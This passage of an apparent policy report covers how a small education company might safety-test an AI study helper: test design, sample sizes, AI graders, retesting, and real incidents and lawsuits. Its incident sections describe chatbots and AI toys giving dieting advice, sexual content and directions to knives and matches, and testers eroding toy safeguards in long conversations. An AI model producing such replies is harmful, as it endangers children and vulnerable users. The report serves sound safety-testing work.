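A company can test how its product treats children without showing any child a harmful reply. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) built a child-safety test using only adults and software. A language model wrote prompts in the voices of children of different ages and of people who wanted to harm them. A clinical psychologist checked prompts about therapy and mental illness and rated 73% of them very realistic. The team revised the ones the psychologist flagged. A practitioner who worked on real child-protection cases reviewed other prompts. The psychologist and 30 parents then judged the models' answers.

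The seven models tested failed on 2% to 58% of the 500 prompts. Only four of the twelve risk areas concern a child using the chatbot, so those totals don't estimate how often a study helper would fail. But the method would suit the company well, especially the expert review.

Its weakness is that adults decide what a realistic child sounds like. Anonymised messages from past lessons would help, if the company has a lawful basis for using them. Pupils could also take part safely, with their parents' consent, by writing down how they would ask for help with fractions or with a quarrel between friends. Adults would then send those messages to the helper and read the replies. Testing can be distressing, so IMDA suggests limiting how long testers do it and giving them support. The company should also get the model developer's permission before testing sexual subjects.

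Careful adults disagree about what is acceptable for a child. When a second parent judged answers to 30 of the *CAREBench* prompts, the two parents agreed on 78%. The company should have two people read a sample of answers in each language, and decide in advance how to handle disagreements. For self-harm, a sensible rule would be to count an answer as a failure if either reader objects.

### Testing the whole product

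The prompts should go through the same system that pupils use, including the system prompt, the school documents and the filters. Goh and colleagues treat the product as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs.

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) shows why testing the parts of a system separately is not enough. The researchers built a safety system for small language models in which an early stage finds evidence and a later one uses it to decide whether to release an answer. When they stopped the evidence from reaching the later stage, the accuracy of its decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although they had not changed the safeguards. Tests of each safeguard on its own could have missed this problem.

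Adding one sentence to the system prompt can also have surprising effects. Khoo and colleagues told six models to help 12-year-olds with maths and to ignore anything irrelevant. When they added a reminder to keep responses safe and appropriate for the child's age, all six models refused fewer of the unsuitable questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals fell from 87.3% to 66.6%. These are old models, and the grader counted almost any real engagement with a question as a failure, so some of the extra answers may have been kind and suitable. But a company could not have predicted the change by reading the added sentence, and would have to read the new answers to know whether they were an improvement.

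If the whole product fails, testing its parts can help find the cause. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a project in which 16 specialist testing firms worked with 17 organisations that had built AI products. One product summarised medical reports for a Singapore hospital and recommended follow-up care. Its testers checked separately whether it had extracted the right facts and whether the recommendation followed from them. The ten-person company could similarly check whether a wrong explanation came from using the wrong page of the syllabus or from misreading the right one.

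Long conversations need their own tests. IMDA says fixed prompts are poorly suited to them and recommends red-teaming, because a tester can respond to what the chatbot has just written. Goh and colleagues left long conversations and multilingual prompts for future work. To test the study helper, an adult could pose as a lonely 13-year-old for 30 messages and see whether the helper starts to encourage dependence.

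### How many answers are enough?

If a product fails on a fraction *f* of prompts of a certain kind, the chance that it gives *n* acceptable answers in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 acceptable answers is just under 5%. A company that sees no failures in 300 prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. The "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* prompts with no failures.

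| Prompts in a group, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Total for 30 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 900 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,000 |

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size are good for finding common faults but can't rule out rarer ones. A single failure in 300 prompts raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate to about 1.6%.

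The 9,000 answers give 95% confidence in each group separately, but not in all 30 together. If every group's true failure rate were 1%, each group would have about a 5% chance of producing no failures, and the chance that at least one group did so would be almost 80%. The company can allow for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of groups. Each group then needs 637 prompts without a failure, for a total of 19,110.

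A small company could use its test prompts better by concentrating on the most serious harms. Self-harm and sexual replies account for 12 of the 30 groups. If the company ran 546 prompts in each of those 12 and saw no failures, the joint upper limit on their failure rates would be below 1%. It could run 100 prompts in each of the other 18 groups and allow one failure per group, which would still keep the upper limit for each below 5%. The total would be 8,352 prompts, slightly fewer than in the simpler plan.

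Very rare failures are much harder to rule out. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. An article in the AI Verify Foundation's report incorrectly puts the number at about 10,000, and IMDA repeats that figure. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63%.

### What the 1% applies to

These limits hold only for the kind of prompt the company sampled, because the calculation treats the 300 prompts as random draws from all the messages of that kind that pupils might send. If the testers wrote only polite, complete sentences in Urdu script, the result wouldn't be reliable for pupils who type Urdu in Latin letters with spelling mistakes. Likewise, a test of single messages can't set a limit for the thirtieth message in a conversation.

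The prompts must also be different enough to count separately. Sending 30 prompts ten times each would show whether the answers are consistent, but it would be less informative than sending 300 different prompts. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts are likewise less informative than 33,600 unrelated ones, because each basic prompt appears in about 21 of them. If the product mishandles one basic prompt, it may fail on many of its versions for the same reason.

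A 1% limit can also sound safer than it is. Suppose pupils send the helper 100,000 messages a month and one in 500 is about self-harm. A 1% failure rate on those 200 messages would mean two bad replies a month, each to a child who may be in distress.

### Can software grade the answers?

Reading 9,000 answers at one minute each would take 150 hours. Many testers therefore use an AI grader, a language model that marks each answer against written instructions. Most projects in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot used one. GovTech found that an AI grader was the most effective way to detect refusals, but Goh and colleagues advise checking any grader against human judgements.

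That check is especially important outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reports a search of a large archive of language-technology research that found 650 papers mentioning AI graders. Only 33 of them focused on multilingual settings or low-resource languages, and only one of those 33 combined the verdicts of several graders. The survey also warns that graders often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, which is more dangerous in a safety test than underestimating it.

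Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five graders on five tasks in 25 languages. The graders' verdicts were often inconsistent across languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably solved the problem, although combining several graders helped. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, and newer graders may do better. In Zhang and colleagues' ten-language study of refusals, the grader matched human checkers on at least 93% of a sample.

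But a grader can agree with human readers most of the time and still be useless. If 2% of the helper's Urdu answers are harmful, a grader that passes every answer will agree with a perfect human reader 98% of the time. The company needs to know the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers it catches.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures and a person checks everything it flags. If the company confirms no failures in 300 answers, the 1% limit applies only to failures that the grader can catch. The limit for all failures is 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%. To lower that limit to 1%, the company would need 373 prompts in each group, or 11,190 in total.

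If nobody checks the flagged answers, the company must also allow for false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship as

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here p is the share of answers that the grader flags, θ is the true failure rate, q₁ is the grader's sensitivity, and q₀ is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly passes. Solving for the true rate gives

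θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the grader flags 6% of the answers, catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of acceptable answers, the true failure rate is about 1.3%, and most of the flags are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for the grader's errors in the same way and estimates the error rates from a sample that people have labelled.

The correction works badly with a weak grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In the example above, the denominator is 0.75, so a one-percentage-point error in p changes the result by 1.3 points. For a grader that catches 60% of failures and passes 55% of acceptable answers, the denominator is 0.15, and the same error changes the result by almost 7 points. If the Urdu grader is that poor, people should read the Urdu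 answers themselves.

Measuring sensitivity takes planning, because a good product produces few failures to test the grader on. If 1% of the Urdu answers are harmful, a random sample of 300 will contain only about three. The company could instead ask an Urdu speaker to write harmful answers, or collect some from the model with its filters switched off. If the grader caught 40 out of 50, its sensitivity would probably be between 67% and 89%. At the lower end, the 1% limit would become 1.5%. Failures from an unfiltered model may be more obvious than those that get past the filters, which would make the grader seem more sensitive than it is.

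### What testing costs

Little has been published on how much time and money this testing takes. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, many of the 17 projects took 50 to 100 hours of combined work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Fees for computing and model use do not appear to have been significant. However, most testers used only a few hundred test cases, and 12 of the products were for an organisation's own staff. The most common difficulty was finding or creating suitable test data, which 13 projects reported.

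The ten-person company would probably find the same. If a bilingual teacher can write 30 good prompts an hour, 9,000 prompts would take 300 hours, twice as long as reading the answers. At £25 an hour, writing would cost £7,500 and reading £3,750. That is a lot for a company that pays £18,000 a year for its model, though it can reuse many of the prompts in later rounds.

The company could save money in two ways. A language model could produce variations on the teachers' prompts, and the teachers could then discard the unnatural ones. But close variations would not count as separate prompts in the calculations above, so the results would be less certain. An AI grader would save more. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,000 answers, people would need less than eight hours to read those 450. Even with the extra reading needed to check the grader in each language, the total would be far less than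 the 150 hours needed to read every answer.

Singapore turned its pilot into an ongoing programme in July 2025, according to the OECD, and the programme still matches companies with specialist testers. A similar service for small education companies could maintain shared sets of prompts in Polish, Urdu and other languages, but each company would still have to run the prompts through its own product.

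### Fixing, retesting and watching

When a test finds a failure, the company might change the system prompt, adjust a filter or choose another model. It should then rerun the whole set of prompts, because IMDA warns that fixing one kind of failure can cause another. If the company keeps adjusting the helper until it passes the original 300 prompts, they are no longer a fair sample, and a perfect score on them no longer supports the 1% limit. The company can still use them to check whether something has got worse, but it needs new prompts to estimate how often the product still fails.

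After launch, the company can compare its assumptions with what pupils actually write. The teachers Khoo and colleagues interviewed thought it was impractical to read every pupil's chat history, so software would have to flag worrying conversations for an adult. The software may miss more of these in Urdu than in English, for the same reasons that an AI grader does. If the company has the right to use the conversations, an Urdu speaker should also read a random sample of those the software did not flag.

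IMDA recommends testing again at scheduled intervals, when users report something that the tests did not cover, and when the product changes significantly. For the study helper, that could mean:

| What happens | What the company tests |
|---|---|
| A new school term begins | A small selection of the existing prompts |
| A teacher reports a new kind of bad reply | New prompts on that subject in all three languages |
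| The company changes the system prompt or a filter | All the existing prompts |
| The company moves to a new model | All the existing prompts, plus new ones for the gravest harms |
| The company adds a language | 10 new groups, or 3,000 prompts |
| The company admits a younger age band | 15 new groups, or 4,500 prompts |

Testing after a change of model is the hardest to schedule, because the developer may give only a few days' notice or none. The company can prepare by keeping its prompts ready to run automatically and deciding in advance who will read the answers in Polish and Urdu. It should also check the grader again on the new model's answers, since the new model may fail in ways the grader doesn't recognise.

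## What has happened where a product was not tested for its users?

In the best-documented failures of AI products, someone outside the company found the fault, often by asking an ordinary question. The public record rarely shows what the seller tested beforehand, so it is hard to tell why the product failed. The seller may have run no test, tested with people unlike its users, or changed the product after testing it. Repeating an old test could reveal a fault that a later change introduced, but would not help if the test left out the people who now use the product.

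| Product | Users | Failure | Cause, as far as the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, a chatbot (2023) | People seeking help with eating disorders | Gave dieting advice | A change after the test, and possibly a test on the wrong users |
| Nabla's transcription tool (2024) | Doctors and their patients | Relies on a model that can invent sentences | Unclear, but speakers with aphasia are at greater risk |
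| Kumma, a teddy bear (2025) | Children | Explained sexual practices and how to light matches | No known test of long conversations |
| Alilo's toy bunny (2025 and 2026) | Children from age 3 | Gave sexually explicit answers two years running | A repair that did not work |
| Talking toys (2026) | English-speaking children | Switched to Mandarin | Unknown |

### Tessa's new feature

Tessa is the clearest case of a product that was changed after it was tested. Researchers built the chatbot to help prevent eating disorders, with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version. It took women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder through eight conversations, on subjects such as exercise and the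 media's ideal of thinness. The researchers wrote the replies in advance, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

The team spent six months reading more than 150,000 messages from users and the chatbot, Tessa, and found some alarming replies. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one described being so underweight that their bones showed, and Tessa's scripted reply congratulated them. The team replaced most of the all-purpose praise with neutral wording. It also used software that classified each message as positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could give a more suitable scripted reply. In the final months, the reviewers found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments.

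The reading took no more than 60 hours, which even a company with ten employees could manage. But the reviewers read more than 2,500 messages an hour, so they must have skimmed and could have missed subtler problems. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports that, in a separate randomised trial, the programme reduced worries about weight and shape among at-risk American women with an average age of 21.

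Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass then changed the product in a 2022 "systems upgrade", adding a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

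In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its human helpline and promoting a chatbot, Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon recommended that she lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours.

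The trial could not have caught a fault in a feature that did not yet exist. A short new test very probably would have caught it, since Maxwell exposed it with only an obvious opening question and a request for more detail. Michigan Public's account does not establish whether Cass ran such a test. It also doesn't name the company that trained the generative model, so it is unclear what that company had tested or warned about.

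NEDA and Cass had already received warnings. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders organisation complained that Tessa had told her to replace chips with "healthy" snacks. Rauws said this was scripted text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the research team, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines. Both reported replies were dealt with quickly, but neither organisation described retesting the rest of the chatbot.

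The original tests may also have involved the wrong users. The researchers screened 210 people and excluded anyone who appeared to have an eating disorder. Another 2,199 people came to the chatbot through social media, some of them anonymously, so the team could not describe the whole group. NEDA later promoted Tessa to people struggling with eating disorders. Advice on healthy eating that helps someone at mild risk could harm someone already starving herself. NEDA therefore had reason to test even the scripted version again before offering it to this wider group.

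The algorithm that Chan and colleagues describe in Tessa helped to select prewritten replies, whereas the feature that Cass added could write its own. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used an AI algorithm from the start, but the example it cites does not support this well. In that exchange, a user wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends, and Tessa replied with praise for the user's "great qualities". Chan and colleagues describe the reply as a standard scripted one and list the algorithm among the remedies.

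### Whisper in the consulting room

NEDA says Cass never told it about the new feature. By contrast, OpenAI publicly warned customers building on Whisper, its speech-recognition model, not to use it in "high-risk domains", as Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reports. OpenAI also recommended against using Whisper to inform decisions if inaccuracy could seriously affect the outcome.

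Nabla, a company with offices in France and the US, nevertheless used Whisper to build a tool that transcribes and summarises medical appointments. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Nabla had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language.

Whisper's best-known fault is that it sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcriptions. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations, according to the summary in *Calm-Whisper* (2025). People with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, were disproportionately affected, especially when the recordings had longer silences.

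Silence seems to be a large part of the problem. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Medical appointments have many silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest or a stroke patient searches for a word. A test on fluent speakers reading aloud would be a poor guide to the model's performance in a stroke clinic.

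These figures are for Whisper rather than Nabla's version, which may produce more or less made-up text. Fine-tuning on medical terms should help a model spell drug names, but there is no obvious reason it would teach the model to write nothing when nobody is speaking. Public accounts do not show whether Nabla tested its tool on patients with aphasia.

Nabla also made its errors harder to find. According to Tom's Hardware, its tool deletes the original audio for privacy and safety reasons, so the company cannot compare a transcript with what people said. Nabla says it detects errors from clinicians' edits to their notes and from their comments. This method counts only the mistakes that clinicians notice. If a doctor accepts a plausible sentence about a dose that nobody mentioned, the sentence will look correct in Nabla's data.

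*Calm-Whisper* describes invented text as less of a concern in recordings that contain speech, because reviewers can usually recognise and remove it. That is more reassuring when the reviewer can replay the recording. Tom's Hardware knew of no complaint against a medical provider over such an error, but a patient would have had trouble proving the error without the audio.

Nabla could protect patients' privacy and still test its tool properly. Volunteers, including people with aphasia, could act out appointments with realistic pauses and consent to the company keeping the recordings. Staff could then compare each transcript with the audio.

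### An hour with a teddy bear

FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four AI toys, but one could not stay online long enough to test. They asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult subjects, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

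In short conversations about adult topics, all three toys tended to change the subject or suggest asking a grown-up, although Kumma often gave some information first. In longer conversations, Kumma explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned. It also said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

Owners could switch Kumma to a different model through a website, so FoloToy needed to test every model it offered. With Mistral Large, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, along with a reminder that matches are for adults.

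OpenAI's policies required its customers to keep minors safe, and the company told PIRG that it offered tools for detecting harmful content and monitored for violations. In August 2025 it had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which gave any toymaker using its models good reason to test them.

Murray and colleagues do not establish what FoloToy tested before it sold the Kumma bear. Unlike some competitors, the company did not claim on its website to have strong safeguards. An adult who spent an hour trying to get Kumma to give inappropriate answers would probably have found the problem, although the toys' answers varied between attempts.

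The sexual conversations are weaker evidence of what a child would hear. A four-year-old might easily ask where the knives are, but Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the testers' sexual questions. The testers were adults who brought up sexual subjects themselves, and in one conversation they persisted for some time.

Another toy in the test, the Miko 3 robot, mostly did not retain earlier messages, so a child could not wear down its safeguards over a long conversation. This probably made the robot duller to talk to, but it also gave its maker less to test. The robot still told a researcher where to find matches when the user's age was set to 5.

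### What happened to Kumma next

FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and promised a full safety audit. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

Reports differ on what happened over the following days. A news story carried by LexisNexis reported that Kumma was still on sale and that FoloToy's website listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Later that month, FoloToy announced that it had restarted sales after a week of review and testing. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that owners could now choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Both reports may be accurate, because the available chatbots could have changed in between. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI told Landymore whether OpenAI had officially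 restored FoloToy's access.

PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report. The bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). So FoloToy fixed the fault, at least for the conversations that PIRG tried. The result does not show that a week of testing was enough in 2025, because FoloToy had another year to change the software.

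*Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) points out that it had also become less clear which model Kumma used. Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, adds that a company that can make a toy safer by remote update could also make a safe toy dangerous. A parent who read the 2026 results could not easily tell whether they still applied to the bear at home.

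OpenAI acted only after an outside group had published its findings. PIRG later tested what developers ask new customers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built an imitation of an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. The test does not show whether the developers would have noticed problems once children started using the product.

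### The toys of 2026

A year after PIRG found that Kumma's filters became less reliable as conversations went on, it found the same weakness in two other companies' toys. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and these two gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. One, a panda from GoLabs, gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The other was a bunny that Alilo markets for children as young as 3.

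The bunny had also failed PIRG's tests in 2025. Alilo told NBC News that December that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG judged the resulting fix insufficient. Alilo may have tested the repaired bunny only in short conversations or tested long ones badly, but the public accounts of its review don't show which.

NBC News tested toys in November 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that a plush cat from Contixo, advertised for children from age 3, described massacres and mass rape in graphic detail. Its subjects included the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Soviet killing of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. A general assistant could appropriately give a history student the same facts, so a developer's general safety test could reasonably have passed these answers, but they were failures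 in a toy for three-year-olds. Tangermann does not identify the model or describe any testing by Contixo.

Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the cat from their online stores. On 23 November, more than 155 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests showed they were safe. By 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that brands must now get Amazon's approval before selling AI toys there and meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

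It is unclear whether Amazon's approval will involve testing the toys. The brands it removed included Alilo, GoLabs and Contixo, but also Miko, which says PIRG's 2026 report found its safeguards the most consistent. Taking toys off a website doesn't protect children who already have them, so the coalition asked the retailers to warn earlier buyers and offer refunds.

Two states have gone further and temporarily banned some of these toys. California's four-year ban covers certain companion toys for under-16s and starts on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban covers certain toys for children aged 12 and under and starts on 22 February. During the bans, good testing alone will not allow a company to sell a covered toy in those states.

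### Failures in other languages

Some of the toys that NBC News tested switched from English to Mandarin without warning. This might confuse a small child, and a parent who does not know Mandarin could not check what the toy was telling the child. Tangermann does not explain why the toys switched. Gnani.AI's adapted model had a similar fault, answering in English when it should have used an Indian language, but the company found it in its own tests.

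A voice product can also fail before the model starts to answer. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a violent video game, and then talked about the game. This happened to several PIRG researchers, including one who had already set up a feature meant to help the robot recognise his voice. A test that used only typed messages would have missed the fault. PIRG's testers were adults, so their results do not show how well the robot understands a five-year-old or a child with a strong Polish accent.

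None of these incidents involved a product that was safe in English and dangerous in another language, and even the toys that switched language failed English speakers. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because American consumer groups, English-language journalists and individual users exposed most of the incidents. A journalist can easily buy and test a $99 teddy bear, but an outsider would find it much harder to test a bank's internal assistant or software that a clinic uses in Hausa.

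The strongest evidence about languages other than English comes from experiments. In one, small models answered medical questions far worse in Hausa than in English.

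## Who is liable when an untested product causes harm?

The company that offers a chatbot to the public is usually the first one an injured person sues, and blaming the software is a weak defense. The firm that trained the model may also be liable. In the US, its liability can depend on how closely it worked on the product. The EU's new product liability rules make it easier to sue both companies. Few AI cases have reached a final judgment, so much of the law still comes from early rulings and older disputes about cars and newspapers.

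### An airline's wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after the journey. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

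In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay a customer C$812.02, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him false information. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It based the award on negligent misrepresentation, which occurs when someone gives false information without taking reasonable care to get it right, and another person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

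The decision is a weak precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an Air Canada employee represented the airline, and the tribunal held no oral hearing. The airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so readers of the decision can't tell whether it ran on a language model or who supplied it. The tribunal didn't mention any tests either. A wrong answer that contradicted the airline's own policy was enough for it to find a lack of reasonable care. If the study helper told a parent the wrong closing date for an exam entry, the ten-person company could expect similar treatment, and a line advising parents to check important facts might not protect it from liability.

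### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A much graver case concerned whether a chatbot app is a product and whether a technology supplier shares liability for it. In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters that was then rated for ages 12 and over. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted to the app within months and believed he had fallen in love with one character. Some conversations were sexual, and another character presented itself as a licensed therapist. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character he believed he loved.

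His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The court had to assume her allegations were true, as American courts do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before any evidence is heard.

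Under strict liability, a rule in American product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product without proof that it was careless. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product. Courts have also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, and earlier claims over video games and the *Dungeons & Dragons* books had failed. The judge, Anne Conway, treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included a lack of age checks, no way to exclude indecent content, and characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering.

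The line is hard to draw for a chatbot because the harm nearly always comes from its words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". On that reasoning, a family could sue over the study helper's missing filter and use the dangerous reply as evidence of the missing filter's effect. Another judge could just as easily treat the suit as a complaint about the reply itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster overstated the ruling when it titled its note *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The ruling decided only that the case could continue, and it does not bind other courts. Conway also acknowledged that courts were split over whether online platforms are products.

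She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If a higher court holds that it is, claims based on what a chatbot writes will become much harder to win.

The court held that, on the facts alleged, the defendants owed a duty of care in negligence because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. It held this even though it found no special relationship of the kind a hospital has with its patients.

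### Google as a maker of parts

Character Technologies trained its own model, so the case is an imperfect guide to products built on another company's model. The claims against Google are closer to that situation. Character Technologies' two founders had earlier developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied Character Technologies with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the company's model.

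Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. Under the rule that Florida follows, the maker of a component is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself, or by a defect in the product that resulted from adding the component, if the maker substantially participated in adding it. The court found enough in the complaint for this claim to continue. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

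The court reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. Google denied making the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The court accepted that Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew. It distinguished Google's computing services, which were allegedly tailored to Character Technologies, from a social network that offers everyone the same features. A developer that sells the same model access to thousands of customers looks more like the social network.

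*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a "complex history" in which the technology left Google and then partly came back. Few model developers have a similar history with a customer, and the company behind the study helper has probably never spoken to an engineer at its supplier.

No court will now test these claims at trial in Garcia's case, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Dawn reported that the cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas and that the terms were secret. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the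 dispute. The settlement leaves open whether the app was defective and whether Google had made part of it.

### A claim against a company with no money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. Besides facing lawsuits, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on court papers and on reporting by 404 Media. To save money, it had stopped developing its own foundation models and become a downstream deployer, adapting models with downloadable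 weights.

The company found buyers at an auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney bid a further $20 million, mainly for a licence. The two bids total $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the reported debts even before legal and banking fees. Both sales needed the court's approval, and the company scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

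Character Technologies still faced private lawsuits over harm to children. It asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a family with an old claim will normally have to seek a share of the sale money instead of suing the app's new owner. Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against the company, and secured lenders are normally paid before people with unsecured injury claims. Because the January settlement is secret, it is unclear whether the company still owed the families it covered anything when it filed for bankruptcy.

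The rule on component makers matters in practice when the app's maker can pay only a few cents of each dollar it owes. A family suing that company then needs a second defendant, and Google could pay any likely award in full.

The study helper's maker could run out of money far sooner. If a court awarded a pupil £500,000 and the company had £50,000 left and no other debts, the pupil would get a tenth of the award. Insurance might cover the rest. In the UK, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets a claimant pursue an insolvent company's insurer directly, but only for what the policy covers. A school choosing a product could therefore sensibly ask for the maker's insurance certificate as well as the test results.

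### When the supplier acts for its customer

Suppliers can also become liable by doing a job that their customers would otherwise do. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday software to screen applicants, and got none of them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

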